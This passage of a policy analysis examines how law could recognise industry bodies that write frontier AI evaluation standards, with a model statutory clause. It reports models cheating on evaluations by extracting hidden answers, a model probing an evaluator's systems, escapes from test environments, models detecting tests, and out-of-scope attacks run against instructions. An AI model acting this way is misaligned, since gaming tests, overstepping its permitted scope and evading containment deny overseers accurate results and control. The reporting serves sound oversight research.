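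The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. They have only four weeks to find auditors, which will be hard because the profession is so new. It is unclear from the quoted wording whether all six companies will share the same minimum standards or each will write its own.

The deadlines will at least make it easier to see when a company breaks its promise. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment but not a fine.

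### What SAFA would lack without a statute

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's body | SAFA, as reported | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act 1934 | Federal oversight, with no statute named | Agreement between companies | Voluntary pledge |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Voluntary testing at first, later compulsory for frontier models | Undecided | Six signatories |
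| Agency approval of rules | The SEC must approve most rules | Not described | None | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no American release for a model that fails | Not described | None |
| Appeal | An internal council, the SEC, then a federal court | Not described | Not described | None |

Without a statute, SAFA could bind only companies that agreed to join. Its membership contract could provide for fines or expulsion, but expulsion from SAFA, unlike expulsion from FINRA, would not put a company out of business.

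SAFA might try the Takeover Panel's old method of cold-shouldering, since AI developers depend on suppliers of chips and cloud computing. But Nvidia's chief executive reportedly helped stop the earlier plan, and if Google, a large cloud supplier, cut off another developer, it would be punishing a competitor. The excluded developer could then bring an antitrust claim, as the makers of plastic conduit and boiler controls did.

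Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

SAFA could not count on the immunity from damages that FINRA has either, because it would not be doing an agency's work. A developer that lost customers after a poor SAFA assessment might sue, and the fear of lawsuits could make SAFA reluctant to criticise developers. SAFA could consult the public on its rules and set up an independent appeals panel, but no agency could stop it from abandoning those safeguards later.

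As a private body that relies on its members' consent, SAFA should not face problems under the private nondelegation doctrine. But the horse racing cases suggest that if Congress later made SAFA's tests compulsory, a public agency would have to control the tests and be able to review a failed result.

### Industry rules now, or public power later?

Self-regulation could begin this winter, while the FRONTIER Act will probably expire in January. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had broken out of test environments. On September 20 an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Common rules for reporting such incidents would help at once and need no new law. The companies know their models best, and they could learn which procedures work before a legislature made them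 permanent.

Zuckerberg goes further and argues that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating. The 2003 blackout is a reason for less confidence in voluntary restraint, because the electricity industry's voluntary standards did not prevent it. A company can also leave a voluntary body as soon as it finds a rule too burdensome.

A supervised self-regulatory organisation is meant to solve that problem. Suppose two developers both think a 30-day safety review is sensible, but each fears losing customers to the other during that month. Neither will wait unless both have to. The organisation can make the review compulsory for both, and industry funding can pay for experts whom a government office could not afford. Nguyen and colleagues think that a FINRA-inspired body reporting to the SEC "could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem". Its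 weakness would be that its overseer knew too little to disagree with it. The SEC had some of this difficulty with FINRA's day-trading rule, and an agency would find frontier AI much harder to judge than day trading.

Amodei favours a federal agency with power to block models. The best argument for one is that releasing a dangerous model puts at risk people who never agreed to it, and deciding how much risk they should bear is not a technical question. Voters can hold a government responsible for that decision, but not a board that companies chose. An agency could also act against a developer that refused to join any industry body, and it would not raise concerns about Congress delegating power to private parties. Anthropic can support such an agency and still help to build SAFA, which could operate until Congress created the agency.

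An administration could also abuse the power to block models, either by using it against a company it disliked or by leaving it unused because it thought safety rules slowed growth. Since the June order disclaims any power to require approval before release, the agency would almost certainly need an Act of Congress, which the President could veto.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. Expert testers would start work quickly, but each company would also see its rivals' products early and have a commercial reason to find fault with them.

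### Would the body shut out smaller developers?

Ferguson warned that the companies' request for an antitrust exemption could look like "moat digging", meaning established firms trying to keep competitors out. According to 李, some people in the industry have the same worry about SAFA, particularly on behalf of open-source developers. A safety review costs roughly the same whether the developer is large or small. If it cost $5 million, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend a tenth of that revenue on one review, while the expense would be negligible for OpenAI.

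A safety test could also put developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, at a disadvantage. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and repair faults after release, but an open-weight developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A test that gave credit for monitoring users would therefore favour companies like the three behind SAFA, even if nobody had designed it to. Such a test might still be justified, because a dangerous model is a greater risk when nobody can recall it. This makes it hard to tell a fair safety rule from one that protects established companies.

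Hassabis tries to answer the objection by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a voice on the board. The exemption protects a start-up only until its models become good enough to compete with Google's, which is when an unfair rule would hurt it most. Seats on the board would help if they carried enough votes to influence the tests and thresholds.

SAFA reportedly does not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in its first round of evaluations. That would spare them the cost at first, but their competitors would write rules they might later have to follow. A public agency could reduce this danger by setting the threshold itself, as Congress would do in the FRONTIER Act.

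### The Council on Foreign Relations authors' advice

In July, when a federally supervised body still looked likely, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy noted that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives. They doubted that this was enough, because the public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen used to be the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI.

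They would instead split the work and its funding into three parts. AI companies would not fund the specifications that define a safe or properly tested model. They would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations, with a national security institute such as RAND working alongside a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

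This is stricter than the system for FASB, in which the companies that follow its standards pay a compulsory fee. The article does not say where the neutral money would come from. Government funding would meet the condition, but it would expose the rule-writers to political threats like those that made FASB retreat on stock options.

The paper's advice on access is easier to carry out. Companies now decide, one release at a time, whether to let outsiders test a model, and they usually require a confidentiality agreement. The paper recommends that each company commit to several years of both funding and access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. SAFA could put this commitment in its membership contract without waiting for Congress.

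The body would also hold secrets that FINRA never handles. An evaluation might reveal how to carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract spies. Under the proposal, the body would have three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearance would use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them.

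They also want scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, with conflict-of-interest rules to discourage them from using the job as a route to work at the AI companies. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats, because the EU or Japan is unlikely to accept standards from a body funded by American companies. The two aims could conflict, since allied representatives might not be allowed to see the classified findings.

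Finally, the authors would have the body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on a particular day. They think the body's early evaluations should carry only "provisional confidence", because the science of testing frontier models is still unsettled.

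## Are frontier AI evaluations settled enough to be written into law?

If a company's right to release a model depends on a test result, the law needs a firmer basis than the "provisional confidence" that may be enough for advice. The law must define what testers are to measure, and competent testers must get similar results when they repeat the test. The pass mark needs a known connection to the harm the law is meant to prevent. The test must also stay useful for longer than it takes officials to change the rule.

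The European toy standard does well on all four counts, and tests of frontier AI models do much worse. A toy part either fits inside the test cylinder or it doesn't, any two inspectors will agree on the result, the cylinder's size reflects what a small child can choke on, and children's throats do not change from year to year.

### One model, three scores

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained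 the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure, but not under either of the other scoring methods. Whoever made this seemingly technical choice would therefore decide whether the duties applied. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. But if a law used that rule to restrict the most capable models, a model that cheated more could score lower and face fewer duties.

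METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible expert judgement, but a court would find it harder to review than a measurement.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for cheating in its hacking tests and found attempts by every model it examined. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for Sol as 12.6 per cent. In one test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes these counts as minimums, because the automated monitor may miss some attempts. Asking the models did not help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than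 half the time. A legal scoring rule would therefore have to specify how testers look for cheating as well as how they score it.

Even the word "evaluation" is ambiguous in European law. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) points out that the AI Act uses it both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it creates.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A clearly defined test may still fail to measure the skill it is meant to. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, models try to repair 500 faults from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent of them were flawed. One required a specific function name that the instructions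 never mentioned, which would cause many correct repairs to fail.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the test. A model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. But OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original fixes or exact wording of some problems, which they must have seen in training. If a law had set a pass mark of 90 per cent, passing could have depended more on having seen the answers than on skill.

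OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so some of those passes must have been on broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

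OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' failures, so the first audit should be read with caution. The second audit is harder to dismiss because it led OpenAI to retract its own advice. A law that adopted SWE-bench Pro in March on that advice would have been relying on a discredited test by July.

One remedy is to keep the test questions secret. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, though it will start with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

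Secrecy does not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. A model may notice a test without ever mentioning it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

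*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a more realistic set-up that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from ordinary use. The study still lists models' awareness of being tested among its limitations, and a later model might detect clues that these models missed.

Tests can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But in AISI's simulated security tests, Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

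Both results could be right, because the tests covered different behaviour. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and warned that the models might have detected the simulation. But a law that favoured the safer model would favour Astra if it used OpenAI's test and Sol if it used AISI's.

### From a score to a harm

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains that developers' safety policies set thresholds by what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet. Some evaluators write a "risk model" that sets out how an ability could lead to real damage. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February 2026 the international network had not agreed whether evaluations should use one.

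A recent British test shows how hard it is to infer a level of danger from an ability. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberate way in. A model had to take control of the research department's Windows computers without being given a login. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

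This is strong evidence of the models' skill but weaker evidence of the danger they pose. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no security team was defending the network. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned them not to treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A regulator could also see the result as a reason for concern, but it does not show how many successes would make a model too dangerous to release.

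The result also depended on how much computing AISI allowed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. AISI had limited some earlier hacking tests to 50 million tokens. Under that limit, at least half of these runs would have stopped before they succeeded, unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens.

### Tests that expire before the rules change

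AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Other tests have become outdated almost as fast. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months. Epoch AI corrected the problems in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers and built a replacement from 20 newer software flaws.

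Legal procedures usually move more slowly than AI tests change. California gave its agency almost 16 months just to publish criteria for independent verification organisations, and 41 months passed between the European Commission's first request for AI standards and its first citation of one. A law that named a fixed edition of a test could be out of date before it took effect. Referring to the latest edition would avoid this, but Epoch AI could then have changed the law simply by correcting its test questions.

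Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can no longer rank them, but it can still show that each has a particular ability. For example, a law that required extra security for any model that solved Zero Energy would still work if all new models could solve it. It would then apply to all of them, and legislators would have to decide whether they wanted that.

### How many runs are enough?

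A model can behave differently each time it takes the same test, so a short series of runs can easily miss a problem. Sol's failure rate in AISI's simulated attacks was 6.3 per cent. If a tester ran the simulation ten times on a model with that rate, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 52 per cent (0.937<sup>10</sup>).

By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

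| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 6.3% | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | $1,680 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% | $5,040 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.1% | $16,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost zero | $50,400 |

The costs are based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a run of Zero Energy. A large developer could easily afford 300 runs of one test, but the total cost would rise if a law required the same certainty for dozens of dangers.

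Testers often use far fewer runs. In an earlier simulated network attack, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten attempts each. Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for their true success rates are about 26 to 88 per cent and 7 to 65 per cent, so the test does not establish which model was better. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes methods that measure this uncertainty better and estimate how difficult each question is.

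However, running a bad test more times cannot correct it. Three hundred runs of one scenario reveal little about a different scenario, and they would not have fixed the set-up error in Zero Energy.

Results may also differ between laboratories. According to the international network's guidance, companies hosting the same model can supply versions with materially different abilities. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have jointly tested the hacking skills of the model Kimi K3. Joint testing pools expertise, but the laboratories can share a mistake, so a court would have better evidence if teams working separately reached the same result on the same model.

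### Fixing the procedure before the pass mark

Legislators can regulate how companies test models before a reliable pass mark exists. The international network's members already agree on much of the procedure. Under their guidance, evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, and keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those that produce the final score. They should also repeat runs, report uncertainty, keep full records and check automated marking against human judgement. An auditor could verify all of this without knowing how dangerous the model is.

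The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of models' abilities. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things. A law on catastrophic risk would need these evaluations most. The network plans to give particular attention to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

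American guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft from CAISI and says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own group, similarly describes its account in *Frontier Capability Assessments* as a snapshot of a rapidly advancing science.

Even basic reporting rules would have helped with Sol. A law could require evaluators to publish a score for each way of handling cheating, as METR did voluntarily. A regulator who saw the scores of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours side by side would know not to rely on any of them.

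A law could also protect an evaluator's right to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR says the staff did not make it change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Evaluators' access and competence are also suitable subjects for early legislation. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have called for outside testers to get the same access as a company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues advise that evaluators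 need skills ranging from cybersecurity to mental health.

The main objection to procedural rules is that a company could test a dangerous model carefully, publish the results and release the model anyway. The European code of practice could allow this. O'Shaughnessy adds that organisations tend to do the minimum when they test only to satisfy a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's register of AI auditors, worries more that companies will test for show, and thinks strong legal duties can prevent it. A duty to test can stop companies from skipping tests, but it is less likely to make them search hard for problems they don't want to find.

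Legislators could give a failed test legal consequences without treating a passed one as proof of safety. A single completed attack shows that a model can carry it out, but ten runs without one are only weak evidence that it can't. A failure could therefore trigger further testing or a report to the regulator. A presumption of conformity would be riskier, because it would give developers legal protection on the basis of passed tests. Officials would still have to define a failure, and Sol's three scores show that the definition must cover cheating.

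## How could a law recognise frontier AI evaluation standards?

California's Act and the FRONTIER Act let each verifier propose its own tests, so neither would produce a common standard, as the model clause below is meant to do. The clause was written for this reference, and no legislature has considered it. It combines parts of existing laws with proposals that others published in 2025 and 2026, and each source is credited where the clause follows it.

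In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier summarises the argument for using a private body: government knows less about AI than developers do, its procedures are slow, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run from Washington. He takes this argument seriously but considers it incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed in similar ways before and faces constitutional barriers. Because the clause is for the United States, where those barriers are highest, officials would approve every standard and do all the enforcing.

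### Who writes the tests, and on what subjects

> (1) The Secretary of Commerce may recognise one or more private bodies to write standards for evaluating frontier AI models, and keeps the power to write such standards directly.

This follows section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the SEC had almost 70 years' experience of company accounts when it applied that section to FASB, and the Commerce Department has no comparable experience with AI. It should hire testers before it recognises any standards body. The June draft of the federal bill would have formally established CAISI, the department's testing office, to write voluntary security standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill gives its oversight work to a new Under Secretary, but one critique, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, argues that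 the bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out.

> (2) Most of the body's trustees, and everyone who votes on its standards, must have had no financial interest in an AI developer or its main suppliers for two years. Voting members work full time and serve one five-year term. The body must publish each draft for at least 30 days and answer objections.

Section 108's two-year rule covers only trustees' ties with audit firms. For AI, the rule must cover developers and the companies that sell them chips and computing. Many skilled testers hold shares in developers and would have to sell them and wait before joining the body. The body could still consult them without giving them a vote, as FASB did when it recruited more than 40 investors and analysts to advise it. In 2003 FASB's members could serve two five-year terms, according to the SEC. Limiting the AI body's members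 to a single term would mean that none of them has to please anyone to be reappointed.

> (3) Standards may cover how to test for the catastrophic risks that this Act lists, and how to record the results. The body may propose which results count as a failure, and must publish how current models would score. Only the Secretary may decide which results count as a failure.

The FRONTIER Act would supply the list of risks. As in Europe, officials would choose the subjects and experts would work out the methods. But a European committee can also end up choosing the pass mark, a political choice that the clause leaves to the Secretary.

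Nguyen and colleagues warn that people will not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The clause is still narrow, because no single body could write competent tests for everything AI might affect. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends keeping a British law narrow.

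The Secretary also needs authority to change which models the law covers. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, the Act would not cover those models.

### What a result would do

> (4) A developer may not release a covered model, or use it widely inside the company, until it has given the Secretary the results of every approved test. If the model fails a test, the developer must wait another 30 days. The Secretary may then restrict the model for up to 90 days at a time. Passing does not create a presumption that the model is safe.

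The duty to test before release resembles a British proposal by Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, to enforce the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul. The 30-day period comes from Hassabis. The power to restrict a model comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, where an order can be limited to certain users or uses, or to the time when certain safeguards are missing. That bill requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but a failed test may show only that a model has a dangerous ability, so the clause lets the Secretary act on the failure itself.

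The clause covers internal use because of a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Two congressmen introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents inside structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

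States could keep stricter rules under the bill outline that Trahan released on November 19, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. She had not published the bill's text by the end of November.

> (5) Covered developers pay a compulsory fee for shared testing tools and computing. Congress pays for the writing of standards, through five-year grants.

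The fee comes from section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the separation of the two budgets comes from Nguyen and colleagues. A fee alone would not protect the body as well as it protects FASB, because so few companies would pay it. If there were five, at least one would provide at least 20 per cent of the money. Five-year grants make it harder for Congress to punish the body for one unpopular standard, though Congress could still repeal them.

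> (6) A standard has no legal effect until the Secretary has published it for comment, had government testers reproduce its results on at least two models, and approved it. The Secretary has 60 days to approve, amend or reject it, including on policy grounds. If the Secretary does not act in that time, the standard is not treated as approved. Test questions may stay secret.

Most of this comes from the securities law and the amended horse racing law, though the securities law treats silence as approval. The repeat tests are an addition meant to stop the Secretary from merely reviewing the body's own case, as the SEC did with the day-trading rule.

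Keeping the test questions secret requires a larger change. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, nobody breaks a Takeover Panel rule if they can show that the Panel had not yet made its text available. The clause on AI evaluations also makes the method and the definition of failure public, but not the questions. The Act punishes people who leak the Panel's confidential information with up to two years in prison, and testers who leak the questions should face a similar penalty.

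### Emergencies, delays and disputes

> (7) Anyone who runs an approved test must report a serious fault in it within seven days. The Secretary may then suspend the test or switch to a reserve version for up to 120 days, but may not relax the definition of failure.

The FRONTIER Act gives a verifier the same seven days to report that one of its earlier findings no longer holds. The ban on relaxing a standard is a response to what happened in October 2008, when the IASB skipped consultation and gave banks a more lenient rule. The normal procedure takes up to 90 days after the body has a draft (30 for comments and 60 for the Secretary), so 120 days leaves a month to write the draft. That is tight, so the body would need a group like FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force, in which about 13 part-time experts propose quick answers for FASB to ratify.

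> (8) If no approved standard covers a listed risk, the Secretary must write a temporary one within six months. Until then, each developer must choose its own test and publish its reasons.

This follows Article 41 of the EU's AI Act, but turns the Commission's option to write a substitute into a duty. The second sentence prevents delays by the standard setter from postponing the requirement to test.

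> (9) A second laboratory must repeat a failed test within ten days if the developer asks. The repeat cancels the failure only if it finds an error in the first test. The developer may also ask for a hearing before officials who took no part in the decision. They must rule within 30 days, and the developer may then go to court. Restrictions stay in force meanwhile, but the Secretary must justify them. A public advocate may challenge a standard or a pass.

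The separation between those who decide and those who hear appeals comes from the Takeover Panel, and the burden of proof and the 30 days come from the FRONTIER Act. The public advocate is new. People whom a dangerous model might harm usually cannot know in advance that they have a reason to appeal, whereas a broker who loses his licence knows that he has one.

> (10) Each standard expires after 12 months and recognition after five years, unless the Secretary renews them. The Secretary may withdraw recognition earlier, for one subject or for all, once someone else is ready to do the work.

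The five-year limit matches how often the electricity body NERC is reviewed, and withdrawing recognition for a single subject follows the European proposal of October 2026. Each standard needs the shorter limit because AI tests go out of date quickly. The last condition is meant to spare developers the uncertainty that American colleges faced when their accreditor lost recognition.

### Four designs for the same test

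Suppose a law requires developers to test, before release, whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The legislature could recognise the body that writes this test in any of the four ways below. The ratings are judgements based on how each design has worked elsewhere.

| Design | Speed | Expertise | Resistance to capture | Legal risk | Control over a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
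| Conditional recognition, as for accounting | Fast | High | Moderate | Moderate in the US | Strong, if an agency enforces the test |
| Statutory panel, as for takeovers | Fastest | High | Weak | Low in Britain, very high in the US | Strong on paper, slow in court |
| Presumption of conformity | Slow | Broad but uneven | Moderate | Low | Weak, since refusing the test is lawful |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low for rules, high for private enforcement | Strong, if membership is compulsory |

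Under the accounting design, the test would bind developers as soon as the body voted for it, and the agency could overrule it later. This is quick, but it is also the part of the design most open to a constitutional challenge.

A statutory panel could write the test and rule on a disputed result within days, without waiting for an agency. The Takeover Panel works without a supervisor partly because the City firms around it have different interests, and an institution that sells shares in one bid may be buying in the next. A panel drawn from the leading AI developers would lack that balance, because an easier test would save all of them money.

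Under a presumption of conformity, a developer could refuse the test and try to show by other means that its model was safe. The regulator would then have to judge an unfamiliar method, perhaps days before release. A developer that passed the test would gain legal protection, which gives developers a reason to lobby for a weak test.

A self-regulatory organisation would have its own testers and could expel a developer that refused testing, though it might be reluctant to expel one of its five main members. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts such organisations only as part of AI regulation, and worries about a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

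Conditional recognition is the best starting point for the United States if the agency must approve each standard first, and the model clause takes that form. It is slower, since an ordinary change could take three months, but it avoids most of the legal risk. Britain could lawfully choose a panel instead, but Parliament would then have to add safeguards that the Takeover Panel lacks, above all a majority of outsiders and a minister or agency with a veto.

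### Three invented cases

In the first case, five developers pay the fee. The body designs a test that measures how much a model improves a novice's score on a harmless laboratory task. The five developers' models raise the score by 8 to 22 points, and the body proposes a failure threshold of 30 points.

Part 3 requires the body to publish those scores with its proposal, so anyone can see that all its funders would pass. Their passing would not prove capture, because the models may be safe. The Secretary would have to ask why the body chose 30, and could set the threshold at 15 instead. The public advocate could go to court if the reasons were poor. These safeguards would not reliably prevent capture if the Secretary also wanted an easy test, because a judge might strike down an unexplained number but would be unlikely to pick a better one.

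In the second case, the Secretary approves a hacking test on January 10. On March 1 a laboratory discovers that a new model's training data included the answers. It must report this by March 8. If the Secretary switches to the reserve version on March 10, the body has until July 8 to get a permanent replacement approved.

The clause works less well if nobody notices the fault. A developer that benefits from an outdated test has little reason to look for faults in it, and the test would stay in force until the following January. The reserve version might also have the same fault. The clause also doesn't cover models that passed the old test, so they would stay on the market. It needs another sentence that lets the Secretary order a retest, like the FRONTIER Act's power to order extra assessments.

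In the third case, a developer plans to release a model on June 15. On June 10 the model completes a forbidden attack in 2 of 100 runs, which counts as a failure. The developer blames a set-up error. The waiting period runs until July 10, and a second laboratory must repeat the test by June 20.

If the laboratory finds the error and the corrected test shows no attacks, the developer can release the model five days late. If the laboratory finds no error, the failure stands even if a retest gives 100 clean runs. A model that completes the attack 2 per cent of the time would still have about a 13 per cent chance of 100 clean runs (0.98<sup>100</sup>). Without this rule, a developer could repeat the test until it passed by chance.

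If the failure stands, the Secretary might on July 10 allow a release only to vetted security companies. If the developer took ten days to ask for a hearing and the officials used all of their 30 days, they would decide on August 19, more than two months after the planned release. If they then found for the developer, it would have needlessly lost that time to its rivals. Such a delay is easier to justify for an open-weight model than for one that a company can switch off. Developers could reduce the risk of delay by testing earlier.

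### Where the analogies break

Bad accounts mostly cost investors and lenders money, and a company can correct them afterwards. A model that helps someone release a pathogen could kill people who never bought anything from its developer, and the developer's customers may not demand caution on those people's behalf. Scholl notes that people who buy a building want a strict fire code so that it doesn't burn down, while some AI customers might prefer a model that has faced fewer checks. He adds that penalties can be small even in accounting. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000.

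Scholl writes that governments have also avoided closing large accounting firms because so few remain. In frontier AI, the regulated companies themselves are few. When a rule applies to four or five developers, everyone can work out whom it will hurt, and a general standard starts to look like a decision about one company's product. The FRONTIER Act calls for yearly reports to Congress that combine incidents without naming developers, but with so few developers, readers could often guess which ones were involved.

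Secrecy makes disputes harder to settle fairly. A developer needs to see a test question to challenge it, but could then train its next model on it. One solution is to show the question only to a security-cleared expert who may not pass it on. Outsiders have even less chance of a fair challenge, because the FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests and only officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a developer's redactions to the public version. The public advocate should therefore be able to read the full report.

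Models also cross borders more easily than companies do. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu take part. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover altered copies of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but American officials could not delete copies from servers abroad.

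The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests that a British law could apply to any company whose systems might have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Britain could then claim jurisdiction over a foreign developer, but the law would be hard to enforce unless the developer had staff, money or customers in Britain.

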